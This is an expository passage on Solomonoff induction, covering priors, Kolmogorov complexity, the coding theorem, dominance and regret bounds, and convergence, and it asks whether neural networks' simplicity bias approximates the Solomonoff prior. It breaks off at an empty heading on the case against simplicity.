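# The Solomonoff prior and the simplicity biases of neural networks

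## Prediction, priors and programs

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) published in 1964. It predicts data by averaging over all computer programs, giving short programs more weight than long ones. The programs' weights before any data come in are the Solomonoff prior. No computer can carry out the calculation exactly, so the theory serves as an ideal rather than a practical method. Neural networks, the practical method behind most current AI, tend to learn simple patterns even when complicated ones would fit the data just as well, although their designers did not set out to give them this bias. Some researchers think this is a sign that networks roughly approximate Solomonoff induction with a feasible amount of computation. Others suspect that the two have little in common and that "simple" means something different in each case.

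### Predicting the next bit

Inductive reasoning draws conclusions about what people have not observed from what they have. Unlike the conclusions of valid deductive reasoning, these can be false even when the premises are true. For example, the sun has risen every day so far, but it does not follow logically that it will rise tomorrow. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what could justify such inferences. Justifying them by their past success is circular, because expecting that success to continue is itself an inductive inference.

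In the mathematical version of the problem, a source produces bits (zeros and ones) one at a time, and after each bit a predictor states a probability for the next. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains that this setup covers more problems than it seems to. Weather records and share prices are already sequences. Sorting items into classes becomes sequence prediction if one lists items, each followed by its class, then adds a new item and asks what comes next.

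A Bayesian predictor starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing data. Suppose it has two hypotheses about a source of bits, one that every bit is a 1 and another that each bit is the toss of a fair coin. If the prior is 1/5 for "all ones" and 4/5 for the coin, the predictor's probability that the first bit is a 1 is 1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 1/2, or 3/5.

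If a 1 arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's old weight by the probability it gave to that bit, then divides by the total so that the weights again sum to one. The weight of "all ones" rises from 1/5 to (1/5 × 1) ÷ (3/5) = 1/3. Two more ones raise it to 1/2 and then to 2/3.

The usual score for a predictor here is its log loss, the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the bit that came next. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction, one bit for a fifty-fifty guess, and infinite if the predictor gave the actual outcome probability zero.

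| Bit that arrives | Weight of "all ones" beforehand | Probability given to a 1 | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 0.74 |
| Second 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| Third 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.42 |

The mixture's total loss is 1.74 bits. The "all ones" hypothesis alone would have had a loss of zero, and the coin hypothesis alone a loss of 3 bits. A predictor's regret against another is its loss minus the other's, so the mixture's regret against "all ones" is 1.74 bits. This regret can never exceed log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits, however long the run of ones, because the mixture always assigns the data at least a fifth of the probability that "all ones" does.

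Bits are also the right unit because any predictor can be used to compress data. A standard technique called arithmetic coding turns the predictor's probabilities into a code whose length is the total log loss plus at most two bits, so better predictions give shorter codes. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to compress the labels of real datasets with trained networks.

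### Why the data cannot choose the hypothesis

The example assumed a prior without justifying it, but some prior is necessary because the data alone don't favor any answer for an unseen input. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with a simple count. Suppose functions assign one of *k* answers to each of *n* inputs, and a learner has seen the answers at *m* of the inputs. Each unseen input can still have any of the *k* answers, independently of the rest, so *kⁿ⁻ᵐ* functions fit the observations. Fixing the answer at one unseen input leaves *n* − *m* − 1 inputs free, so exactly *kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹* of the fitting functions give that answer, whichever answer it is. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

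Their example has 19 inputs and 19 possible answers, both numbered 0 to 18. The learner has seen three points: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8, and 11 goes to 11. Almost anyone would guess that 0 goes to 0. But 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, agree with the three points, and for each of the 19 possible answers, exactly 19¹⁵ of them, about 15 quintillion, give that answer at 0. A learner whose prior gives all functions equal probability therefore assigns probability 1/19 to each answer. Its log loss at each new point is log₂ 19, about 4.25 bits, the same as if it had seen no data.

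The function *f*(*x*) = *x* may seem an obviously better guess than a more complicated function that fits the same data. Ebtekar and colleagues test that intuition with a rival, *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), calculated modulo 19 (keeping only the remainder after division by 19). The added term is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the rival also fits the data perfectly, but it predicts 9 at input 0, where *f*(*x*) = *x* predicts 0. Classical learning theory advises choosing from a small class of functions, since a small class is less likely to fit the data by luck. This advice does not favor either function, because the straight lines modulo 19 form a class of 361 functions that contains *f*(*x*) = *x*, and one can write down another class of exactly 361 that contains the rival. The second class looks rigged, but its size gives no reason to prefer the first.

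So a learner needs an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. It can't learn this bias from experience alone, because choosing a bias is itself a learning problem and the same counting argument applies. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine evolution as the learner. Each creature in a huge population computes a fixed function, and each day only those that give the right answer survive. After three days, every survivor is right about 4, 8 and 11. But if the first generation was a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors still do no better than chance on day four.

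This result has limited practical relevance because the count treats every function as equally likely. Rathmanner and Hutter call that assumption absurd for any real situation, since nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks the next is as likely to be white. Almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random resist compression, but Goldblum and colleagues found that the real ones they tried compress well. The world people collect data from therefore has a great deal of structure, which a learner with a suitable bias can exploit. That answers the practical worry but not Hume's, because the evidence for structure comes from the past.

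The count does show that prediction requires a prior preference among hypotheses. The natural candidate is a preference for simple hypotheses, known as Occam's razor after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, but it requires a definition of simplicity. Low polynomial degree works for *f*(*x*) = *x* but fails for "round *x* down to a multiple of ten", a simple rule with no simple polynomial form.

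### Simplicity as program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give a standard example: a string of 10,000 ones, which a short program can produce by repeating "print 1" 10,000 times. Apart from a fixed overhead, the program needs only about 14 bits to specify the number 10,000. For a string of 10,000 fair coin tosses, with overwhelming probability no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it, so *K* is about 10,000 bits.

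The proof again works by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than *m* bits, and each program outputs at most one string. Hence fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program more than *k* bits shorter than itself. For the coin tosses, the chance that such a program is more than 20 bits shorter than the sequence is below one in a million. However, some strings that look random do have short programs. For example, a short program can print any number of the binary digits of π.

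The programs in the definition run on a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer, given a suitable translator. Ordinary programming languages such as Java and LISP qualify, assuming unlimited memory. Switching to a different universal machine changes *K* by at most the length of a translator, which does not depend on the string.

When two bit strings are written one after the other, the boundary between them is lost, so 00 followed by 00 looks the same as 0 followed by 000. A self-delimiting program includes the information needed to tell where it ends. One crude method is to write as many ones as the string has bits, then a zero, then the string, so that 101 becomes 1110101. This roughly doubles the length. A better method encodes only the string's length this way and then writes the string itself, which adds about 28 bits to a string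 of 10,000 bits.

In a set of self-delimiting programs, no program is the beginning of another. If a machine is fed fair coin flips, the probability that the first flips spell out a particular program of ℓ bits is 2 to the power −ℓ. Since no program begins another, the flips can spell out at most one of them, so the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as the weights of a prior, in which every extra bit of program halves the weight. Solomonoff's prior builds on this idea by giving a piece of data the probability that a universal machine, fed coin flips, produces output beginning with that data.

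Back in the example of the 19 values, *f*(*x*) = *x* needs almost no program, and rounding down to a multiple of ten needs little more. The cubic rival has to contain the numbers 4, 8 and 11, which amounts to writing the observed inputs into the program. A typical function on those values has no pattern whatever, and its program has to list all 19 answers, at some 81 bits. (With objects this small, the choice of machine can easily outweigh such differences. The theory comes into its own with long strings.)

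### What a neural network is

A neural network is a fixed formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Its inputs are also numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The next layer does the same with those results. The last layer's outputs become probabilities for the possible answers. Engineers choose the layout of units and connections, called the architecture, in advance. Each setting of the weights then determines which function the network computes.

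Training is the search for a good setting of the weights. It usually starts from random weights and measures the loss, very often the log loss defined above, on examples with known answers. It then uses calculus to work out, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, hence the name stochastic gradient descent. The procedure makes no explicit use of programs or their length.

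Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran the best-known test of how many functions a neural network can fit in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the training labels with random ones, so the labels no longer had any relation to the pictures. A network with about 1.65 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on new photographs, where guessing gives 10%. When trained the same way on the true labels, the network again reached 100% on the training set, and it scored 85.75% on new photographs. The researchers had switched off the usual methods for discouraging complicated solutions, such as a penalty on large weights, so those cannot explain the good score.

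They also proved that even a simple two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labels on *n* examples of *d* numbers each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, also concludes from the random-label experiments that what a network can express does not explain why it generalises.

This is the same situation as with the 19 values, but on a much larger scale. Some of the weight settings that fit the true labels perfectly would give nonsense on every new photograph, but training rarely finds them. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) say that the learning algorithm has to choose between perfect fits, and does so by an inductive bias that nobody explicitly designed. The popular account is that this bias favours simple functions. One possible reason is that simple functions occupy more of the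 space of possible weights, so a random setting is more likely to produce one.

Researchers disagree about how far to take the account. Goldblum and colleagues hold that networks are biased towards data of low Kolmogorov complexity, as the real world seems to be. Ebtekar and colleagues go further and see evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Tom Sterkenburg is sceptical. In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), he argues that one can present any computable predictor as an approximation to Solomonoff's, given a suitable choice of universal machine, so we learn almost nothing about a network just by describing it this way. He would rather ask which data a network's particular bias suits and which it doesn't. Both sides can accept that networks have some bias towards simplicity, but they dispute whether it is the one Solomonoff defined, which covers all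 programs and weights them by length, or something weaker.

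## How the Solomonoff prior is defined and why short programs dominate it

A fair coin produces a hundred ones in a row with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Every other string of a hundred bits has the same probability, yet anyone who saw a hundred ones would doubt that they came from a coin. Laplace remarked on this around 1800 but lacked the mathematics to make the doubt precise (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007, *Algorithmic probability*). Solomonoff's prior makes it precise by using coin flips to write a program, which then produces the data. A program that prints ones for ever is short, so it turns up fairly often by chance, while most strings of a hundred bits have no comparably short program.

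Solomonoff circulated a manuscript called "An Inductive Inference Machine" at the 1956 Dartmouth conference on artificial intelligence, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. He published the theory in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) and warned in the abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous. In a letter to Kolmogorov, reproduced in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), Levin traces the universal measure to his 1970 article with Alexander Zvonkin. His 1971 dissertation, available in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), proves the main theorems about the measure.

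### Coin flips as a program

The definition uses a monotone machine, a computer that reads its input one bit at a time from left to right, writes its output one bit at a time, and can never erase what it has written. It has unlimited working memory and need not stop, which suits prediction because a sequence of data may go on indefinitely.

Fix a universal machine of this kind. A finite input *p* is a minimal program for the string *x* if the machine has read exactly *p* at the moment it writes the last bit of *x*. The Solomonoff prior, as Troiani and Murfet (2026) define it in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, is then

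M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum runs over all minimal programs *p* for *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits.

Including only minimal programs prevents double counting. If the machine prints *x* after reading a single 0, it also prints *x* when the input starts with 00 or 01, but these cases are already part of the event that the first flip is a 0. As with self-delimiting programs, no minimal program for *x* is the beginning of another, so their probabilities add up to the chance that the output begins with *x*. The predicted probability that the next bit after *x* is a 1 is M(*x*1)/M(*x*).

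We can illustrate the arithmetic with a toy machine that does only three things, and so is not universal. If the first input bit is 0, it prints zeros forever. If the input starts with 10, it prints 0101… forever. If the input starts with 11, it copies the remaining input to the output.

| Output begins with | Minimal programs | M |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 and 110000 | 1/2 + 1/64 |
| 0101 | 10 and 110101 | 1/4 + 1/64 |
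| 0110 | 110110 | 1/64 |

A fair coin would give each of these strings probability 1/16, but the toy prior makes 0000 thirty-three times as probable as 0110. After 0000, the probability that the next bit is also 0 is M(00000)/M(0000) = (1/2 + 1/128) ÷ (1/2 + 1/64) = 65/66, or about 0.985. Only the copying program can produce 0110, so after that string the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

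With each further zero, the toy machine's probability of a 1 roughly halves. On a universal machine it falls far more slowly, because some programs print exactly *n* zeros and then a 1. Such a program has to contain the number *n*, which usually takes about log₂ *n* bits, so its weight is about 1/*n*. Levin proved that the probability of a 1 after *n* zeros is typically around 1/*n*, up to factors of order (log *n*)². Numbers with short descriptions are exceptions. For example, the prior gives a 1 a higher probability after exactly 2¹⁰⁰ zeros than after a typical number of zeros of that size. Levin applies the rule to sunrises. After ten thousand years of them, someone who knew nothing else about the sun would put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at about 1 in 3,650,000.

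### The missing probability

If the output always continues after *x*, the next symbol must be a 0 or a 1, so M(*x*0) + M(*x*1) equals M(*x*). This holds for the toy machine, but the sum is smaller when the output can end after *x*. If the program 10 instead printed 01 and then nothing more, M(01) would still be 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16, but M(010) and M(011) would be only 1/32 each. These add up to 1/16, and the missing 1/4 is the probability that the output ends after 01.

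A universal machine can run every program, including those that fall silent, so M always loses some probability in this way. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure, meaning that its total may fall short of 1. Deleting the silent programs is not an option, because no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever print another bit. (This is a form of Alan Turing's halting problem.)

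A computer can still approximate M(*x*) from below. It runs all programs in rotation, a few more steps each time, and adds 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) whenever it finds another minimal program *p* for *x*. The total approaches M(*x*), but nobody can tell at any stage how far below it the total is. A function that some program can approximate from below like this is called lower semicomputable. Levin proved that the lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly the ones that monotone machines produce from coin flips.

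We can rescale M so that the probabilities of a sequence's two continuations add up to the probability of the sequence itself, though Hutter and colleagues caution that this introduces other theoretical weaknesses. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence, or even the universe, ends. Sterkenburg finds this strained. If binary sequences can encode any prediction problem, they can also encode the possibility of an ending, so missing probability isn't needed to represent it. He thinks semimeasures are needed mainly so that the class can have a universal element. That seems the more natural reading, since the missing probability comes from programs that stop producing output for any reason.

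### The same prior as a mixture

The toy prior is also a Bayesian mixture, like the mixture of "all ones" and a fair coin. It gives weight 1/2 to "all zeros", 1/4 to "zeros and ones alternate" and 1/4 to "each bit is a fair coin toss". For 0000, these hypotheses contribute 1/2 × 1, 1/4 × 0 and 1/4 × 1/16, which again add up to 1/2 + 1/64.

The same holds for a universal machine. Its input can begin with a code for any other monotone machine, and from then on it treats the remaining bits as that machine would. The coin spells out a code of *c* bits with probability 2^(−*c*), and later flips become the other machine's random input. Hence, as Ebtekar and colleagues show, M is exactly a weighted sum of the semimeasures of all monotone machines, where each weight is 2 to the power of minus the code's length. By Levin's theorem, these machines cover every lower semicomputable semimeasure. The usual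 way to write the mixture is

ξ(*x*) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(*x*),

where the sum runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that approximates ν from below. This version uses only the shortest program for each ν, so it does not equal M exactly. But the ratio of M(*x*) to ξ(*x*) stays between two fixed positive numbers, whatever *x* is. Every ν has a positive weight, so M(*x*) is also at least a fixed fraction of ν(*x*) for all *x*, a property known as dominance, on which the theory's guarantees rest.

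The mixture form shows that the hypotheses include random sources as well as fixed patterns. Troiani and Murfet distinguish deterministic programs, which fix the output completely, from samplers, which keep reading input and use it as a source of random numbers. A sampler for a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.7 is a short program, even though almost every sequence it produces requires a long description.

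### The coding theorem

M(*x*) adds up the weights of infinitely many programs. Short programs don't obviously contribute the most to this sum, since there are far more long ones. A string with no short program might still get a high probability from an enormous number of long ones.

The coding theorem excludes this for single finite strings. The setting is slightly different: the universal machine now runs self-delimiting programs, each of which prints one string and stops. Let m(*x*) be the probability that the machine prints exactly *x* and then stops when its input comes from coin flips. The theorem, which Levin published in 1974, is

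−log₂ m(*x*) = K(*x*) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an error that stays within fixed bounds for all strings. In other words, m(*x*) equals 2^(−K(*x*)) up to a constant factor, and 2^(−K(*x*)) is the weight of the shortest program alone.

Half of the theorem is immediate, because the shortest program for *x* contributes 2^(−K(*x*)) to the sum. So m(*x*) is at least 2^(−K(*x*)), which means −log₂ m(*x*) is at most K(*x*).

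The other half requires turning a high probability into a short program, and *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) gives a construction. Each finite string of bits corresponds to a segment of the interval from 0 to 1, made up of the numbers whose binary digits start with that string. A string of ℓ bits occupies a segment of length 2^(−ℓ), so a long segment corresponds to a short string. A computer approximates m from below for all strings at once. Each time its estimate for some *x* rises past a higher power of one half, say 2^(−*k*), it reserves the next free stretch of the interval, of length 2^(−*k*−1), for *x*.

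The stretches for a given *x* all have different lengths, each a power of one half, so their total is less than twice the longest, which comes to less than m(*x*). The values of m add up to at most 1 over all strings, so the interval has room for all the stretches.

The longest stretch for *x* is at least a quarter as long as m(*x*), and any stretch contains the whole segment of some bit string that is at least a quarter as long as the stretch. That bit string serves as a codeword for *x*, and its length is at most −log₂ m(*x*) + 4. To decode it, a fixed program repeats the allocation until it reaches the stretch that contains the codeword's segment, then prints the string to which that stretch was allocated. The universal machine can run this decoder with a constant number of extra bits, so K(*x*) is at most −log₂ m(*x*) plus a constant. The proof does not require the exact value of m(*x*),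 which no program can compute.

So a string with many long programs must also have a short one. Suppose 2⁸⁰ programs of 100 bits print *x*. Together they contribute 2⁸⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻²⁰ to m(*x*), so *x* also has a program of about 20 bits, plus the constant.

Long programs are still plentiful, since padding a short program with useless instructions produces them. Gács shows that the number of programs of length *n* for *x* is about 2^(*n* − K(*x*,*n*)), where K(*x*,*n*) is the complexity of *x* and *n* together. Each has weight 2^(−*n*), so together they contribute about 2^(−K(*x*,*n*)). Describing both *x* and *n* takes at least as many bits as describing *x*, up to a constant, so the programs of any one length contribute at most a constant factor more than the shortest program. Short programs dominate the prior in the sense that the shortest one accounts for at least a fixed fraction of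 the total, though not necessarily most of it.

### Why prefixes are harder

Prediction needs M, which applies to the beginning of a sequence rather than a finished string. The matching complexity is Km(*x*), the length of the shortest program whose output begins with *x*. −log₂ M(*x*) can't exceed Km(*x*), because the shortest program contributes one term to the sum that defines M(*x*). Levin conjectured that the two differ by at most a constant, but Péter Gács disproved this in 1983, as *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* recounts.

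The earlier proof fails because beginnings overlap. An output that starts with 01 also starts with 0, so the stretches for 01 must lie inside the stretches for 0. The estimates for different continuations also rise in an unpredictable order. The space for *x* may therefore end up as many scattered pieces, with a large total length but no single piece long enough to give a short program.

The gap is still small. Strings of a fixed length *n* do not overlap, so the earlier proof works if the decoder is given *n*. Specifying *n* takes K(*n*) bits, which is less than 30 for a million-bit sequence, plus the usual constant. A gap of that size hardly matters when M(*x*) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

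Keeping only the shortest program would still be a mistake. On the original toy machine, the shortest programs for 0000, 00000 and 00001 have weights 1/2, 1/2 and 1/128. Dividing as before would make the next bit a 0 with probability 1 and a 1 with probability 1/64, which adds up to more than 1. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* proves that the total exceeds 1 at most positions in any sequence whose shortest programs grow much more slowly than the sequence. Summing over programs is therefore part of what makes M a coherent predictor. Hutter and colleagues connect this sum with Epicurus's maxim to keep every explanation that agrees with the observations. M combines that maxim with Ockham's preference for the simplest explanation.

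### What "simple" means in the theory

People who call Solomonoff's prior a bias towards simplicity may mean that a string gets a high probability if a short program prints it, or if many programs print it. The two meanings are nearly equivalent by the coding theorem, agreeing up to a constant for finished strings and up to a logarithmic term for beginnings of sequences.

A simple source, however, can produce data that are simple in neither way. Gács describes a sequence of decimal digits in which every second digit comes from π and the others are random. Any program that prints 10,000 digits of this sequence has to contain the 5,000 random ones, at about 3.32 bits each, so with overwhelming probability K is around 16,600 bits. That is half the figure for 10,000 random digits, but still large. The rule behind the sequence does fit into a short program, so as the data accumulate, M's probability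 for the correct digit of π tends to 1, and its probability for each possible random digit tends to 1/10.

An inequality in Gács's notes separates the two parts. If the data come from a computable source μ, then

K(*x*) ≤ −log₂ μ(*x*) + K(μ) + *c*,

for some constant *c*. The first term is the log loss that a predictor would suffer even if it knew the source. The second is the length of the source's own description, and this is where the preference for short programs affects learning. When a scientist chooses a simple law with some noise over a complicated law without noise, the relevant simplicity is that of the source. In the toy mixture, the fair coin keeps its respectable weight of 1/4 although it makes each particular string of any length improbable.

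Researchers disagree about how much of the prior's merit comes from simplicity. Hutter and colleagues point out that three definitions lead to the same m, up to constant factors: the probability of each output under coin flips, the quantity 2^(−K(*x*)), and the largest of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. They take this agreement as a sign that m is objectively important. Sterkenburg sees less significance in the link with program length. Replacing the fair coin with almost any other computable source of random input still gives the same family of universal semimeasures, so long as the source gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. The weight of a program then no longer depends only on its length. In his view, dominance explains why these predictors are reliable, and it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

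Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend Solomonoff induction, concede that any prior is a simplicity bias in some language, because one can design a code that gives the shortest codewords to the most probable strings. This doesn't weaken the coding theorem, which concerns a machine chosen in advance and given coin flips as input. But "simple" has little meaning until someone specifies the language in which to measure it.

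### What the prior leaves out

The Solomonoff prior weights programs by length and ignores running time, so a program that needs a trillion years for each bit has the same weight as an equally short one that finishes at once. This matters for pseudorandom generators, which are short algorithms that expand a key into a long sequence that looks random to every practical test. Gács notes that their existence follows from unproven but plausible assumptions. Suppose the generator and a 256-bit key fit into a program of 2,000 bits. M then gives the output a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so M's total log loss is at most 2,000 bits, however long the sequence runs. The sequence is simple by Solomonoff's standard, but a predictor with realistic computing time could not use that simplicity and would lose about one bit for each bit of the sequence, or about a million bits on a million-bit sequence.

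Smoothness does not determine the length of a function's shortest program either. A very short program can compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in an input is odd, by going through the input and switching its answer at each 1. But parity is as far from smooth as a function can be, since changing any single bit of the input reverses the output. A straight line is perfectly smooth, but if its slope has 10,000 random decimal digits, a program that computes it exactly needs about 33,000 bits.

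The same line shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to program length. It has two adjustable numbers, one of which takes many bits to write down. A polynomial with a million coefficients, all equal to 1, has a tiny program. Program length depends on how many bits it takes to specify the parameters, given any pattern among them that the program can exploit. Statisticians often penalise a model for each parameter regardless of such patterns. The two approaches are connected, because some of the samplers in M carry out Bayesian learning with an ordinary parametrised model. Troiani and Murfet use these samplers to derive an upper bound on −log M(*x*) from the geometry of the model's parameters.

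## What makes the prior universal

Solomonoff's prior is universal because each computable predictor can beat it by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the sequence. The proof takes one line. A second theorem, that the prior's predictions approach the true probabilities, follows from the first in a few steps. Simplicity does not appear in either proof, and researchers disagree about how much the preference for short programs contributes.

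### Dominance and regret

A prior ξ dominates a predictor ν if there is a constant *c* > 0 such that ξ(*x*) ≥ *c* ν(*x*) for every sequence *x*. The constant may depend on ν but not on *x*.

A universal prior must do more than give every string some probability. A machine that copies coin flips to its output can print any string, but it prints *n* zeros with probability 2^(−*n*), while the predictor "all zeros" gives them probability 1. Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that the copying machine does not dominate "all zeros", because no fixed *c* > 0 satisfies 2^(−*n*) ≥ *c* for every *n*.

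A mixture dominates all its members automatically. If ξ gives weight *w* to ν, then ξ(*x*) ≥ *w* ν(*x*), because the other terms are never negative. The regret of ξ against ν is therefore

log₂(1/ξ(*x*)) − log₂(1/ν(*x*)) = log₂(ν(*x*)/ξ(*x*)) ≤ log₂(1/*w*).

This proof uses no property of *x*, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the bits, as Ebtekar and colleagues allow. The limit of log₂ 5 bits in the earlier mixture of "all ones" and a fair coin is an example of this bound.

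In the mixture M, a predictor with a 100-bit code on the chosen universal machine has weight at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. M's total log loss can therefore exceed the predictor's by at most 100 bits. Over a thousand predictions, that is an average of a tenth of a bit each, which is large given that a blind guess between two outcomes has a loss of one bit. Over a billion predictions, it is a ten-millionth of a bit each. M's loss may be lower than the predictor's by any amount.

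Many ordinary Bayesian priors offer no such guarantee. Suppose a statistician treats the colours of ravens as tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and regards all biases from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This prior gives *n* black ravens in a row probability 1/(*n* + 1). Its regret against "all ravens are black" is log₂(*n* + 1) bits, which is about 20 after a million ravens, about 30 after a billion, and has no upper limit. The regret is unbounded because the prior gives zero weight to a bias of exactly 1. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that no number of black ravens can then confirm the hypothesis. If we give half the weight to "all ravens are black" and spread the other half evenly over the biases, the regret stays below one bit. After *n* black ravens, the probability that all the others are black is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

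The regret bound limits the total loss but doesn't determine when the loss occurs. Two short programs can output the same million bits and then diverge, and M may incur the loss from its uncertainty between them only at that point. Hutter therefore warns that a bound on the total loss gives no guarantee about the next prediction.

The length of a rival's code can also overstate the regret. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival beats M by at most the number of bits M would save on the data if it were given the rival's code, plus a constant. If that code contains a million random bits unrelated to the data, they add a million bits to its length but almost nothing to this bound.

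### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that M's predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable measure μ generates the data. Let K be the length of μ's code. The proof starts from dominance and has three steps.

1. On every sequence, M's log loss exceeds μ's by at most K bits, so the expected excess is also at most K bits. In natural logarithms, this is K ln 2.
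2. Log loss adds up over the sequence, so the expected excess is a sum with one term for each prediction. If the true probability of a 1 is *p* and M's is *q*, the term is *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)), a quantity called the relative entropy.
3. Pinsker's inequality says that this relative entropy is at least 2(*p* − *q*)². For example, if *p* = 1/2 and *q* = 1/4, the two quantities are about 0.144 and 0.125.

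Twice the expected sum of squared errors is therefore at most K ln 2, which gives

Σ E[(*p* − *q*)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K ≈ 0.347 K.

For K = 100 the limit is 34.7, and it covers the entire infinite sequence. (M's probabilities for 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1. M then gives 0 a probability below 1 − *q*, which increases its loss, so the inequality still holds.) Hutter states the theorem using a different measure of error, the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. That version holds for any finite alphabet, and its limit is K ln 2, or 69.3 for K = 100.

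An infinite sum of squares is finite only if the errors shrink to zero, so M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The bound also limits the expected number of poor predictions. With K = 100, the expected number that miss the true probability by 0.1 or more is at most 34.7/0.01, or about 3,470.

For example, suppose the source is a deterministic program of 100 bits, and someone always guesses the bit to which M assigns the higher probability. Each wrong guess means that M gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, and so incurred at least one bit of log loss. The total loss is at most 100 bits, so at most 100 guesses can be wrong. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser limit, about 1.4 times the program's length, because it derives the figure from a theorem that also covers random sources.

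Hutter gives a bound of this kind for random sources. Let E be the expected number of wrong guesses for a guesser who relies on M, and E* the expected number for one who knows the source. Then √E − √E* is at most √(2K ln 2), which is 11.8 for K = 100. With that K, E is at most about 12,500 when E* is 10,000, and at most about 1,024,000 when E* is a million, so the relative disadvantage shrinks as E* grows.

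No predictor could do much better than M on all sources at once. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sources that each print a different string of 100 bits and then zeros forever. Any predictor's probabilities for these strings add up to at most 1, so its average loss over the sources is at least 100 bits. Each source has a code of about 100 bits plus a constant, so a loss of about K bits is unavoidable when the source is unknown.

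The bound on total errors can still be very pessimistic for a particular source. Hutter gives the example of a stream that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. The total bound allows for around a million errors, but anyone who has seen the image once or twice expects to see it again. A separate bound on future errors accounts for this by replacing the complexity of the source with its complexity given the data so far, plus a small term for the length of the data. After the first image, the bound on future errors is a constant.

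The theorem requires only that the true source be among the hypotheses, a condition usually called a "grain of truth" (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*). Observations need not be independent, and the source may change over time. It could change its behaviour after a million steps, for example, as long as some program describes the whole course of events.

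M can predict well even when the true source is outside its class. For example, a coin's bias could be a number that no program can compute, so no hypothesis in the mixture matches it exactly. But treating all biases as equally likely gives a computable prediction method, which over a million tosses typically loses only about 10 bits more than predicting with the true bias. M dominates this method, so by Hutter's argument its extra loss is at most those 10 bits plus a constant.

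### Reliability and optimality

Sterkenburg distinguishes two senses in which a predictor might be universal. It is reliable if its probabilities converge to the true ones, and optimal if it never does much worse than any other predictor in a given pool.

Solomonoff's theorem establishes reliability only under the assumption that the source of the data is computable. Sterkenburg considers the claim that nature produces only computable sequences hard to evaluate. The regret bound requires no assumption about the source but covers only computable rival methods. This restriction is easier to defend, since any method people can carry out is presumably computable. Sterkenburg compares this reasoning to an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who conceded that nobody can prove induction will succeed but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does.

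M is optimal but not reliable on some sequences that no program can compute. Suppose each bit is the one to which M assigns the lower probability. M then never gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2, so its predictions do not converge to the truth, which makes it unreliable. It is still optimal because the regret bound holds on every sequence, and no computable predictor can beat M by more than a fixed number of bits.

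This kind of optimality concerns total loss and does not make good predictors agree on every sequence. Two Solomonoff priors built on different universal machines each have bounded regret against the other, but Sterkenburg notes that for any such pair there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. M also isn't computable, so it is not one of the methods people could carry out.

### The case against simplicity

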